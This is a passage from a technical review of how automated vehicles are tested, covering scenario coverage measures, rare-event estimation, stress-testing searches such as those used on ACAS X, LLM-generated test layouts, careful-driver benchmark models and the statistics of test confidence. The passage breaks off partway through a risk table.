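Nine runs could have achieved the same score, because no parameter has more than nine bins. The bins form 7 × 5 × 8 × 9 × 6 = 15,120 full combinations. Chandra Shekar and Arab give the number of runs as "1,000+" in most places, but as exactly 1,024 in their summary of the results. Those runs covered at most 6.8% of the combinations, and less if any runs repeated one.

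Even 6.8% overstates the coverage, because half of the runs tested encounters between vehicles and had no pedestrian or cyclist whose speed and angle could count. The 512 runs that did involve one can cover at most 3.4% of the combinations. The set of tests may still be a good one. Covering every pair of values takes at least 72 runs (9 × 8), so 512 well-chosen runs could easily have done it, and pair coverage would have been a much more informative result to report.

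Chandra Shekar and Arab also say they tested 87% of the "critical" combinations, such as high speed with little time to collision, but they do not say how many critical combinations there are. If a combination means one value for each of the five parameters, 512 runs can cover 87% of the critical ones only if at most 588 of the 15,120 combinations are critical. A short list of critical cases may be sensible, but readers would need to see it to judge the 87%.

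The coverage index leaves out weather and lighting, although the study varied both and at least one of them affected safety. Chandra Shekar and Arab noticed that in rain and low light the sensors sometimes detected people late, which led to sharp braking or late avoidance.

The comparison with other methods has a similar problem. Chandra Shekar and Arab give manually written scenarios an index of 0.68 and their own method 1.0, but anyone with the list of bins could write nine scenarios by hand and score 1.0. The researchers also chose the bins. If they had split every bin in two, there would be 483,840 combinations, and the same 1,024 runs would cover about 0.2% of them.

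### Measuring a database of recorded traffic

A catalogue can have gaps before anyone runs a test. De Gelder and colleagues propose one measure of how well a database covers the operational design domain, and three of how much of the recorded traffic the database captures. They tried all four on HighD, a set of drone recordings of more than 40,000 km of driving at six places on German motorways. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles as the one under test and sorted the traffic around it into ten scenario categories, such as cut-ins and overtaking, which gave about 237,000 scenarios.

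To measure coverage of the ODD, they use tags for its relevant features, such as "truck" or "vehicle in the left lane ahead". N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C with tag L, and n is the number of examples that the analyst wants for each pairing. The formula is

coverage = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories),

where the sum runs over every tag and category. The minimum stops thousands of common scenarios from making up for a missing rare one. If an analyst wants 100 examples, a pairing with 5,000 counts as 100 and a pairing with 12 counts as 12.

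With 18 tags, HighD scores 100% for n = 10. The published counts give about 97% for n = 100 and 88% for n = 1,000. Almost all of the loss at n = 100 comes from two categories in which the vehicle under test changes lane itself. For example, forty thousand kilometres of motorway driving include only 12 scenarios in which it changes lane with another vehicle behind it while a neighbouring vehicle moves to the right. This pairing is fairly ordinary, but it would be hard to estimate a distribution from so few examples.

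The tags in this trial described vehicles and their movements, so the 100% doesn't cover rain, darkness or road layout. De Gelder and colleagues suggest taking tags from the ODD description and calculating a separate score for each group, such as weather or road type. They also warn that some pairings will always have almost no examples, since few cars cut in on a single-lane road.

The time-based measure is the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario. It also has a version with n, for moments when several scenarios should overlap. HighD scored about 75%. During the other 25%, either there was no other vehicle or none was doing anything in the ten categories. De Gelder and colleagues point out that adding a category, "no vehicle ahead", would raise the score to 100%. So would replacing all the categories with two, "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere", but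 that would make the database useless.

A recording can score well on time while the database ignores half the vehicles in it. The actor-based measure therefore takes the set A of relevant road users and the set B of those with a main part in some scenario:

coverage = |A ∩ B| / |A|.

HighD scored 100% for vehicles directly ahead and within 10 metres. The score fell as the analysts included vehicles further away, in other lanes or behind. Only one of the ten categories has a main actor that can stay behind the vehicle under test throughout, and none has a main actor two lanes away. A developer worried about collisions from behind could see from this that the catalogue needs more categories. Finding such gaps is probably the best use of these measures.

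The last measure extends the actor-based measure by accounting for time. It calculates the share of each relevant road user's time nearby that is included in at least one scenario, then averages these shares. If a car stays alongside for 20 seconds but is part of a scenario for only 5 of them, it counts as fully covered under the actor-based measure and 25% covered under this one.

Improving all the scores at once is difficult. To capture more of the recording, analysts add categories for unusual events, but those have few examples, so the tag score falls. Errors by the software that detects scenarios also affect coverage, which rises if the software reports cut-ins that did not happen and falls if it misses real ones. De Gelder and colleagues leave the question of what scores are good enough to future work.

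A broader review from the SUNRISE project, *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (De Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025), also sorts scenario metrics into six types. Coverage is the breadth of a set of scenarios, and diversity is how much the scenarios differ from one another. Completeness is whether each description has enough detail. Criticality is how dangerous a scenario is, and complexity is how hard it is for the driver or system. The sixth type is exposure.

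Whether a scenario description is complete depends on the vehicle being tested as well as on the scenario. De Gelder and colleagues give the example of a system that responds differently to cars of different colours. A description without colours is incomplete for that system but would be fine for another. Checking the file format does not catch such omissions, and a valid file can describe two vehicles driving through each other. A catalogue could therefore have an entry for every part of the ODD and still contain unusable scenarios.

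### Whole traffic scenes and standard lists

Parameters work well when a scenario has two cars, but a busy junction may have twenty road users, and the number changes from moment to moment. Mühlenstädt and Bause represent a traffic scene as a graph. Each road user is a node, and the connections between nodes record relationships such as following, driving alongside or approaching from the opposite direction. Software then searches the graph for small standard patterns called archetypes, such as one car following another while a third drives in the next lane.

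One study defined 18 archetypes by hand and applied them to 17,000 real scenes from six American cities and 2,050 simulated scenes from CARLA. Overall, the archetypes accounted for 62% of road users, a measure called "node coverage". The other 38% could be in either dangerous or harmless situations that no archetype describes.

Four-vehicle patterns in which a car moves out of the lane at a junction appeared in 8.2% of the real scenes but only 0.3% of the simulated ones. Simple following was more common in simulation, at 42.3% of scenes compared with 31.8% of real ones. Mühlenstädt and Bause also looked for gaps within an archetype, flagging any speed range that held at least 0.5% of the real cases and had a simulated density below 15% of the real one. In scenes with a car ahead and another alongside, the simulation had too few neighbouring vehicles at 12–15 m/s (about 43–54 km/h).

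Writing archetypes by hand limits the method to patterns that somebody has thought of. As an alternative, Mühlenstädt and Bause trained a neural network to turn each graph into a list of numbers, so that similar scenes lie close together. A region with many real scenes and no simulated ones indicates a gap, even if nobody has named the pattern. An engineer still has to look at the scenes to work out what they have in common.

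The analysis used single moments, so it measures coverage of scenes rather than of scenarios as they develop. The graphs contain no weather or lighting. The simulated traffic was largely random and wasn't meant to form a proper catalogue, so the results are evidence that the method can find gaps, but not that CARLA users generally have them.

Developers can also use an existing list of conflict types. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) takes 95 types from a large American study of everyday driving, including 17 kinds of rear-end conflict and 8 of turning across another vehicle's path. Human annotators label some short clips, a large vision-language model learns to label more, and a smaller model then learns to do the same with less computation, using data that the vehicle's software has already processed. The developer can't improve the score by shortening the list. However,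 the list comes from human driving, so it has the same weakness as accident records, and a single wrong label could make a missing type look covered.

Situation coverage, the measure for which Alexander and colleagues set their two conditions, is the share of listed situations that the tests have produced, where a situation is a possible arrangement of the vehicle and its surroundings. In *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Franco-Vivo (2025) measured it on a simulated straight road, 99 metres long, with one to five pedestrians.

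Some of the pedestrians moved at random, while others waited until the car was close or planned a path that brought them near it. Franco-Vivo called a test "interesting" if a pedestrian stepped into the car's way while it could still avoid a collision, and ended the test there. When there were few pedestrians, the non-random ones produced more interesting tests but lower situation coverage, because the tests ended sooner and fewer situations had time to occur. Choosing a method on coverage alone would have favoured the random pedestrians, even though they were worse at creating the situations the tests were for.

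### Estimating what nobody has seen

All of these measures compare tests or recordings with a list that already exists. Statisticians have a way to estimate how much is missing from the list, called Good-Turing estimation after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If a fleet has recorded N events and N₁ types of event have occurred exactly once, the probability that the next event is of a new type is approximately

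P(new) = N₁ / N.

An event would have been new, given all the others in the record, only if its type occurred once. The share of such events is N₁/N, where N₁ is the number of types that occurred once and N is the total number of events.

Suppose a fleet has recorded 10,000 events that engineers consider worth cataloguing, and 40 types have occurred only once. The chance that the next event is of a new type is then 40/10,000, or 0.4%. A car that encounters five such events per hour would meet an uncatalogued type about every 50 hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would meet about 200 uncatalogued events a day, or one every few minutes, even though the catalogue covers 99.6% of events.

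The estimate assumes that the recorded events are independent and are a random sample of those the fleet will meet. Data from Phoenix in summer can't be used to estimate the chance of a surprise in Oslo in January. Scenarios written by experts or generated by software are not a random sample of traffic, so the formula works only for the part of a catalogue drawn from recorded events.

The estimate of what the catalogue misses also depends on what counts as a type. If analysts treat all cut-ins as one type, few types will have occurred only once and the estimate will be low. If they separate cut-ins by vehicle, weather and road, many more types will have occurred only once and the estimate will be higher. Analysts need to fix the types before counting, and to base them on differences that could matter to the vehicle. Even then, a new type is not necessarily dangerous, because software trained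 on mattresses in the road may also handle a sofa well.

Philip Koopman, an expert on automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that developers may not be able to make a vehicle safe by finding surprises on the road and fixing them one by one, as they often hope to do. The approach may fail if surprises have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a huge number of very rare types together make up a substantial share of the risk, because fixing any one type would then barely reduce the total.

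The illustrative table below compares two fleets with the same Good-Turing estimate. All their other events belong to common types.

| | 110 rare types, each 1 in 10,000 events | 40,000 rare types, each 1 in 10 million events |
|---|---|---|
| Types seen once in the first 10,000 events | About 40 | About 40 |
| Types seen exactly twice | About 20 | Almost certainly none |
| Chance that the next event is new | 0.4% | 0.4% |
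| The same chance after 50,000 more events | 0.003% | 0.398% |

The fleet with 110 rare types can solve its problem by driving more. The other fleet would discover about 200 new types in the next 50,000 events. Even if its engineers fixed every one, about 39,800 would remain and the chance of a surprise would hardly change.

The Good-Turing estimate would still be correct for the fleet with the heavy tail, staying near 0.4% as the data grew. Developers could use it to check Koopman's worry against their own records by seeing whether the estimate falls with more driving and whether many of the rare types have appeared a second time. If the estimate does not fall, adding scenarios from the road is a poor plan, and the safety case has to rest on how the vehicle behaves in situations outside the catalogue.

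### The declared domain and the real one

All of this evidence may concern conditions other than those the vehicle will meet. ISO 34503, the international standard for describing operational design domains (ODDs), has a separate term, "target operational domain", for the conditions in which a vehicle actually operates. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp note that the vehicle has to be safe in those conditions, whatever it was designed for. They leave to future research how to measure how much of the target operational domain an ODD covers.

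A developer could start by recording traffic, weather and roads along the intended routes, then calculating the share of driving time in which every condition falls within the declared ODD. If that share is 98%, a car that drives for ten hours a day will spend 12 minutes outside the tested conditions. The estimate would miss anything the sensors didn't record, and conditions change with the seasons and roadworks. But it would still be more informative than a perfect score against the developer's own description.

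### The wording of the UN guidance

Regulators are now deciding what to accept as evidence of coverage. The UN is preparing guidance on how to interpret its new rules for automated driving, which include draft UN Regulation 185. The Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July (United Nations, 2026). On 30 April, the European Commission's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed an explanation of the paragraph on coverage. It lists four items assessors can use: the operational environment, the vehicle's behavioural competencies, the types of scenario and compliance with the rules of the road. According to a footnote, no single item can robustly document coverage.

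Under the proposal, assessors should also consider how the four items depend on each other, which may matter more than the footnote. A developer could test heavy rain, cut-ins, emergency braking and the local speed limits, and report 100% on all four items, without ever testing a cut-in in heavy rain. The five tests that included every value of ten parameters left combinations untested in the same way.

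It is not yet clear whether the footnote will stay in the text. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) records that the working party on automated vehicles received a revised version in September and asked for it to go to its parent body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations. The forum is due to consider the text in November 2026 and could adopt it in March 2027. UNECE's account of the September meeting doesn't mention the coverage paragraph.

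The EU has guidance on its 2022 regulation for fully automated vehicles, with an appendix on generating scenarios and on coverage. Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) stress in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* that following the guidance is voluntary and that manufacturers may show compliance in other ways. A manufacturer can therefore choose its own measure of coverage if it can persuade the approval authority to accept it.

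## How are harder versions of a scenario found, and which failures count?

A set of tests can include every pair of values in the cut-in scenario and still miss the combination that makes the vehicle crash. Testers can look for that combination with search-based testing, in which software chooses each new test based on the results of earlier ones. Adversarial variation means changing a scenario to make the system fail.

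The software repeatedly picks a value for each parameter, runs the resulting concrete scenario in a simulator, and scores how close the vehicle came to harm. It uses the scores so far to pick the next values. Recording only passes and fails would not distinguish a comfortable pass from a pass by a few centimetres, so the software would have no basis for choosing the next values.

### Scoring a near miss

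A widely used score is time to collision (TTC), the time until two vehicles would touch if both kept their present speeds:

TTC = gap / (speed of the vehicle behind − speed of the vehicle in front).

In the cut-in described earlier, the automated vehicle drives at 110 km/h and the other car at 85 km/h. Suppose the automated vehicle reacts after one second and then brakes at 6 m/s². The lowest TTC is 6.2 seconds with a gap of 50 metres, 1.9 seconds with 20 metres and 0.6 seconds with 12 metres. The vehicle passes all three tests, but the software tries shorter gaps because the scores are falling, and at 8 metres the cars collide.

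TTC misses several aspects of risk. A car two metres behind another at the same speed has no closing speed, so its TTC is infinite, although it would probably crash if the car in front braked. TTC also ignores severity, so one second from a collision at 5 km/h scores the same as one second from a collision at 100 km/h. And the formula covers only movement along the road, so it doesn't measure how fast a car in the next lane is moving sideways.

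Software that searches for low TTC has these same blind spots, so it will avoid tailgating scenarios, however dangerous they are. Testers therefore also use other scores. Chandra Shekar and Arab, for example, also measured the closest distance, the vehicle's braking and steering, and the severity of any collision.

### Choosing the next test

The simplest method is random sampling, which ignores the scores and draws every test from the same distribution. If that distribution matches real traffic, the share of tests that fail estimates how often the failure would happen on the road. But if one combination in 10,000 causes a crash, testers need about 30,000 random tests for a 95% chance of finding one.

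Evolutionary search imitates natural selection. The software might run 50 random cut-ins, keep the ten with the lowest TTC, mix their values to make 50 new tests, and change a few values at random. After some generations, most of the tests are dangerous, but they may all be near-copies of one failure. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, cite a study in which an evolutionary search found failures in a robot's obstacle avoidance that manual and random tests often missed, but they add that such methods need extensive configuration.

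Bayesian optimisation suits simulations that take minutes or hours each, because it can find a failure in few runs. After every run, the software fits a statistical model that predicts the score for untried parameter values, with a margin of uncertainty. It then runs a test where a very low score is plausible, either because the prediction is low or because the uncertainty is large. After cut-ins at 50 and 20 metres, for example, it would probably try a gap well below 20 metres. The predictions tend to get worse when there are dozens of parameters, or when the outcome changes abruptly, such as at the distance where a sensor can no longer detect an object.

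Testers usually use evolutionary search and Bayesian optimisation to find the lowest score, which may come from an event that will hardly ever happen. For example, a search that can control an oncoming car will soon make it swerve across the road at the last moment.

### The most likely way to fail

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, look for the most likely failure instead of the worst one. They treat the surroundings as an opponent of the system under test. At each time step, an algorithm chooses the disturbances, meaning anything random in the surroundings, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's next step. In the terms of reinforcement learning, the disturbances are the algorithm's actions, and the rewards are:

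- at each step before the end: log p(x | s)
- at the end, if the system has failed: a fixed bonus
- at the end, if it has not failed: −d

Here p(x | s) is the probability of disturbance x in situation s, and d is how far the system was from failing. The penalty d guides the search towards failures, much as TTC does. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among the paths that end in failure, the most likely one has the highest total.

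Suppose a car can crash in two ways. In the first, ten ordinary events happen in a row, each with a probability of 0.5. In the second, nine events happen, each with a probability of 0.9, and then an oncoming driver swerves across the road, with a probability of one in a million. The first path has a probability of about 1 in 1,000 and the second about 1 in 2.6 million, so the algorithm should report the first.

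The method comes from tests of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was developing to replace TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on large aircraft. Both systems detect a possible collision and tell the pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. Lee and colleagues looked for one failure, the near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

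The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program, so the testers couldn't see its internal state. Their algorithm therefore chose the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator rather than the disturbances themselves. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) gives another reason for choosing seeds: the simulator's models of sensors, aircraft and pilots were too complicated to control explicitly. The same seeds always reproduce the same flight, so the algorithm could return to a promising moment and try different seeds from there, and engineers could replay every failure.

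Lee and colleagues let the search vary how pilots flew when they weren't following an instruction. The search found a near collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft. In one of them, ACAS X told a pilot to climb, but the aircraft crossed in height during the five seconds before the pilot responded. The pilot then climbed towards the other aircraft from below. Random sampling found no near collisions in the same computing time on a laptop.

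The algorithm chose the disturbances to cause collisions, so the 18% is not an estimate of risk. In a separate set of almost six million simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near collision in about 1 in 5,700, compared with 1 in 4,600 for TCAS. Random sampling on that scale shows how often a system fails. To get a rate from the search, which shows how the system fails, testers would have to correct for its bias towards dangerous cases, for example by importance sampling.

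With three aircraft, the search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these, ACAS X instructed all three aircraft to climb at the same rate, so they converged without gaining vertical separation. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and each of the three had received contradictory messages from the other two. The developers already knew about this problem, so the result is good evidence that the search finds real faults, but not that it finds new ones.

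Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS in parallel and rewarded the algorithm when only one of them failed. They searched 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best paths from each. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 ended in a near collision for ACAS X, and 39 did for TCAS when they reversed the roles. A developer could use the same method to find failures introduced by a software update. However, the 28 failures came from only ten encounters, so a count of failures can greatly overstate the number of separate problems.

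Which failures count as "most likely" also depends on the probabilities in the simulator. Some of the near collisions happened because a pilot suddenly accelerated towards another aircraft. Lee and colleagues thought this was even rarer than their model implied, because real pilots get an earlier traffic alert that the simulator left out. Finding such a failure doesn't settle whether to fix it, because making ACAS X intervene sooner in these cases would also give pilots more unnecessary instructions in ordinary flight.

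### Scenarios from learned models

Generative models can produce the scenario itself, whereas the methods described so far vary an existing one. One kind, a learned traffic model, is a neural network trained on recorded driving to predict how road users respond to each other. Testers can use one to generate many continuations of the same scene and keep the dangerous ones.

*Can AI Generate more Comprehensive Test Scenarios?* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 31 studies of scenario generation. Its examples include TrafficGen, a 2023 model of how vehicles interact, and SEAL, which combines reinforcement learning with human driving skills to create dangerous situations. Such models are attractive because the other cars should still behave realistically, but a model trained on few near-crashes has little basis for predicting what people do in one.

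Language models work from written descriptions instead. Hodge and colleagues used them to test a simulated robot that has to visit numbered tiles around a circular room in the right order without hitting obstacles. One language model writes the layouts and another criticises them. The robot attempts each layout 50 times. The first model writes a similar layout if the robot succeeds 45 times or fewer, collides more than 24 times or visits less than three-quarters of the tiles on average. Otherwise, it writes a new kind of layout.

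Hodge and colleagues compared 512 layouts from language models with 512 from each of two random generators. The robot completed 82.0% of its attempts on one random set and 79.6% on the other. It completed a smaller share on the language models' layouts and hit more obstacles. On one of those layouts, with a dense cluster of obstacles near the start, it collided 144 times in 50 attempts. The random layouts covered the floor more evenly, so Hodge and colleagues recommend using both methods.

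This comparison probably makes the language models look better than they are. They usually chose 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, the most that the rules allowed. Both random generators chose between 1 and 20 tiles. One chose between 1 and 10 obstacles, and the other chose between 5 and 10. A random generator that always used 10 obstacles and 20 tiles might have found just as many failures. Some of the generated layouts also broke the rules by having more than 10 obstacles. In others, the only way to a tile was narrower than the robot, so no navigation software could have got the robot there.

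Hodge and colleagues don't report what share of the layouts anyone judged realistic, but they do show that the quality of the layouts depends heavily on the instructions given to the language model. When they left out the description of the room, the model made obstacles larger than the rules allowed, and when they left out the description of the robot, it put obstacles on the robot's starting point.

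Chandra Shekar and Arab checked 200 of the CARLA scenarios their language model generated. They report that 94.2% had no syntax errors, 91.5% matched the written description and 89.3% contained everything the description required. It is unclear what they counted, since 94.2% of 200 is not a whole number. A scenario could also score well without being realistic if it faithfully matched an impossible description.

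The most basic check of realism is that no vehicle in the scenario accelerates, brakes or turns harder than real vehicles can. Zhou and colleagues warn that language models can write scenarios that make sense as text but contain impossible movements. Testers can also compare the generated speeds and gaps with recorded traffic, or ask experts to judge them. But a strict comparison may reject the rare events that testers want to find. All the earlier surveys that Zhou and colleagues compared call validating scenarios a major challenge and point to the lack of standard measures of quality. Until such measures exist, a study that reports more failures than another may simply have accepted less realistic scenarios.

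### Weather, faults and altered objects

A search can vary anything the simulator represents, including fog, a failing sensor or the appearance of a road sign. Testers can get weather probabilities from local records, but for sensor faults they need reliability data and have to allow for several sensors failing together, as in the shuttle whose sensor data all arrived late. Lee and colleagues assumed perfect sensors in their ACAS X tests, so their search could not have found failures that depend on sensor noise. Some failures may be artefacts of the simulator, for instance if its fog affects the camera but not the laser scanner.

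Someone may also alter an object on purpose, for example by putting stickers on a stop sign so that image-recognition software misreads it as a different sign. Testers can search over the position, size and colour of the stickers. Adaptive stress testing also needs a value for p(x | s), but traffic records can't supply a useful one here, because a person who wants to fool the software will choose whichever pattern works. The tester therefore has to decide which alterations the vehicle must withstand. A human driver would usually still recognise the sign, so it is hard to excuse the vehicle's failure just because such stickers are rare. An opponent who adapts during a mission is even harder to represent.

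### Could a careful driver have avoided the crash?

A search for harder versions of a scenario will always find a crash if it can vary the scenario freely enough. For example, no vehicle can avoid a collision if another car cuts in one metre ahead and brakes hard, so if every crash counted as a failure, every vehicle would fail. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* therefore divides critical scenarios into preventable and unpreventable ones, depending on whether a simulated "competent and careful human driver" avoids the collision. It provides two models of this driver as guidance.

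In the first model, the driver treats the other car's sideways movement as normal wandering up to 0.375 metres from the centre of the lane. Beyond that, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then builds over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². The driver brakes only if the time to collision is below two seconds.

Suppose the automated vehicle is closing on the other car at 10 m/s. If full braking were immediate, the driver would need

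10 × 1.15 + 10² / (2 × 7.59) = 11.5 + 6.6 = 18.1 metres.

With the 0.6-second build-up, the figure is 21.0 metres. At a gap of 20 metres, the simpler calculation would wrongly class a crash as preventable when the model driver can't avoid it. The constants assume a dry road with a friction of 1.0. If a wet road halved the braking, the simpler calculation's result would rise from 18.1 metres to 24.7. UNECE lets testers add parameters for friction, curvature and lighting.

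These distances apply from the moment the other car leaves its wandering zone, which happens before it crosses the lane marking. This difference determines the result for the cut-in with an 8-metre gap, where the closing speed is 25 km/h and the driver needs 13.1 metres. If the lane is 3.5 metres wide and the other car is 1.8 metres wide, the car moves 0.475 metres sideways between leaving the zone and reaching the marking.

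When a car cuts in with a gap of 8 metres at the lane marking, whether the crash is preventable can depend on how long the lane change takes. If the car changes lanes at a steady speed in three seconds, it reaches the marking 0.4 seconds after the driver behind could first notice the movement. The gap was 10.8 metres when the movement became noticeable, so the crash is unpreventable. If the lane change takes seven seconds, the gap at that point was 14.6 metres, and the crash is preventable.

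The second model represents a driver who anticipates. It brakes if the other car could move across before the automated vehicle has passed it, in proportion to the danger. The two models can start braking at very different distances. At 110 km/h behind a car doing 85 km/h, the first doesn't brake until the gap is below 14 metres. By the regulation's formulas, the second begins to brake gently at about 104 metres if the other car is drifting towards its lane.

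Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, compared both models with real drivers. They took 38 near-crashes in which a driver had braked for a car cutting in, all from a large American study of everyday driving. They reconstructed the vehicles' movements, removed the driver's braking and let each model respond instead. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash.

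| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which it braked | 34 | 38 |
| Braked later than the real driver | 27 | 10 or fewer |
| Median difference from the real driver | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes (real drivers had none) | 3 | 0 |

In three events the first model detected the cut-in but never braked, because the time to collision stayed above two seconds. No crash followed, so this was reasonable. Its three crashes are more worrying, because in all of them the other car moved sideways quickly. Olleja and colleagues point out that the model's delay is the same regardless of urgency, whereas research on rear-end crashes shows that real drivers' response times depend on it. Judging an automated vehicle against this model can therefore excuse a collision that ordinary people avoided.

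The second model has the opposite problem. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the real driver. Olleja and colleagues describe a car that drifts slightly within its lane, then suddenly cuts in. The model avoids the crash because it already slowed down when the car drifted. A tester would therefore class the crash as preventable, even though a careful human might not have avoided it.

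The sample is small and includes only events in which the drivers avoided a crash, so no model could have crashed less often than they did. This selection probably made little difference, since only three of the 685 recorded cut-ins from which the sample was drawn were crashes. The drivers weren't unusually experienced either, as two-thirds were under 35. Olleja and colleagues conclude that both models need substantial improvement if regulators are to use them, and the first model's three crashes alone seem enough to justify that conclusion about it.

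### Crashes that nobody could avoid

Unpreventable crashes, which a model driver would also have had, belong in the estimate of risk but not in a pass-or-fail test. A test that every vehicle fails can't separate good vehicles from bad ones. But these crashes injure people just as badly as other crashes do, so an estimate of how many people a fleet will injure has to include them.

On this view, the developer would sort the failures that a search finds roughly as follows.

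| What the search found | Fails the test? | Enters the risk estimate? |
|---|---|---|
| A crash that the model driver avoids | Yes | Yes |
| A realistic crash that the model driver can't avoid | No | Yes, according to how often it happens |
| A crash that needs physically impossible movements | No | No |
| A crash outside the operational design domain | Not this test, but the vehicle should recognise that it has left its domain | Yes, if vehicles can end up there |

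The reply works only if the developer makes the estimate and the scenario starts early enough. A vehicle that passes a queue of slow traffic at 110 km/h will meet cut-ins where a collision is already unavoidable, but it could have prevented many of those collisions by slowing down ten seconds earlier. If every scenario starts at the cut-in, the tests will never show this. Lee and colleagues had a similar problem with one of their near collisions, because it was unclear how the aircraft could have reached their starting positions.

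Testers can also compare impact speeds. In the three-second cut-in with the 8-metre gap, the first model driver still crashes, but braking reduces the closing speed from 25 km/h to about 21. An automated vehicle that doesn't brake has done worse than the driver, even though the driver couldn't prevent the crash. UNECE also expects automated vehicles to prevent some of the crashes that the model driver can't. In this cut-in, a vehicle that starts braking within half a second of the other car crossing the marking could avoid the collision.

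## What do test results say about risk in service?

A developer whose vehicle has passed 3,000 cut-in tests may report "95% confidence" that it is safe. Engineers use "confidence" for at least three different quantities, and a developer who mixes them up in a safety case can claim far more than the tests support.

### Three meanings of "confidence"

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that, in classical statistics, 95% confidence in a bound means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every test. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the tested system's failure rate is within the bound.

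The probability that a system is faultless, given that it passed its tests, is an assessor's degree of belief. To calculate it, the assessor states what they believed before the tests and updates it by Bayes' theorem. Suppose that one system in 100 is faultless and that the other 99 fail once in 1,000 tests on average. A faulty system has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests, so faulty systems that pass outnumber faultless ones by about five to one. After 3,000 passes, the probability that the system is faultless is only 17%. Someone deciding on deployment needs this probability, but they have to be able to defend the starting assumption.

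The third quantity is the system's own score for its output, such as "pedestrian, 0.95". The software can use it while driving, for example to slow down when it is unsure. The score is evidence of reliability only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the detections scored 0.95 are correct. To check this, engineers sort detections into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share that were correct. A common summary is the expected calibration error,

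Σ (n_b / N) × |share correct in bin b − average score in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of detections in bin b and N is the total.

Confidence scores can be well calibrated on average but far too high in some conditions. Suppose a system makes 10,000 detections with a score of 0.95, and 9,500 are correct, so calibration at that score is perfect overall. If 9,000 of these detections were made in daytime and 8,910 of those were correct, then only 590 of the 1,000 made at night were correct. Engineers therefore need to check calibration separately for each important condition. They also need another test for missed pedestrians, because they receive no score.

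It can also be difficult to determine whether a system's decision was correct. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that either allows a planned movement or intervenes. The recording shows what happened after a movement the monitor allowed, but if the monitor made the car brake, a safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. Analysts then have to reconstruct what would have happened if the car had made the planned movement.

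### What 3,000 passes show

The mileage calculation gives the statistical bound too, with tests in place of miles. A system that fails once in 1,000 tests passes n independent tests in a row with probability 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995.

If a system passes n tests with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below some small value p therefore takes about 3/p tests with no failures, or about 3,000 tests for a rate of 1 in 1,000. If one test fails, the tester needs about 4,700 tests in total to support the same claim, and with two failures about 6,300.

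The bound applies to the population the tester sampled. If the tester spread the gaps evenly between 5 and 60 metres, the bound applies to cut-ins with gaps distributed that way, not to cut-ins in traffic.

The tests also have to be independent, and neighbouring variants of one scenario are not. Running one concrete scenario 3,000 times in a simulator with no randomness gives the same result every time, so it counts as only one test. Changing the gap from 20 metres to 20.01 adds almost no information. It isn't a problem if two random draws from traffic happen to be similar. But if a tester picks 30 situations and makes 100 variants of each, those 30 choices determine which parts of the traffic the tests can cover.

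Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this:

effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of variants in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 tests are worth about 59, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 5%. Unfortunately, if every test passes, the results contain no information about ρ. The tester has to justify a value from knowledge of the system, or cautiously count only the 30 groups.

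Similarity between tests can also be useful. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, propose a driving test that assumes an automated vehicle that passes one case will probably pass similar ones. They assume that a pass on a harder case covers a smaller range of similar cases, and they use these assumptions to calculate a "confidence" that the vehicle has a particular skill. In their cut-in example, they set the probability of no hidden failure near a passed case to 1, so the confidence comes from the assumption that the vehicle would also pass similar cases.

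*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Autoware, an open-source driving system, on 36 cut-in cases, each run three times. Autoware passed them all. If the 36 cases had been random draws from traffic, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would still have been 8%. The paper also gives a reason to doubt that assumption. At a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes replanned its path around a merging car and then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a specific relative position, so Autoware would have passed a test that used a slightly different one.

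### Weighting failures by exposure

To turn failure rates per test into a risk on the road, Op den Camp and de Gelder multiply three quantities for each scenario and add up the results:

risk = Σ exposure × probability of a crash × severity of the crash.

The example below leaves out severity and compares two classes of scenario. It assumes that the tests in each class were independent and representative.

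| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 10 per hour | 1 per 1,000 hours |
| Test results | 0 failures in 30,000 | 5 failures in 100 |
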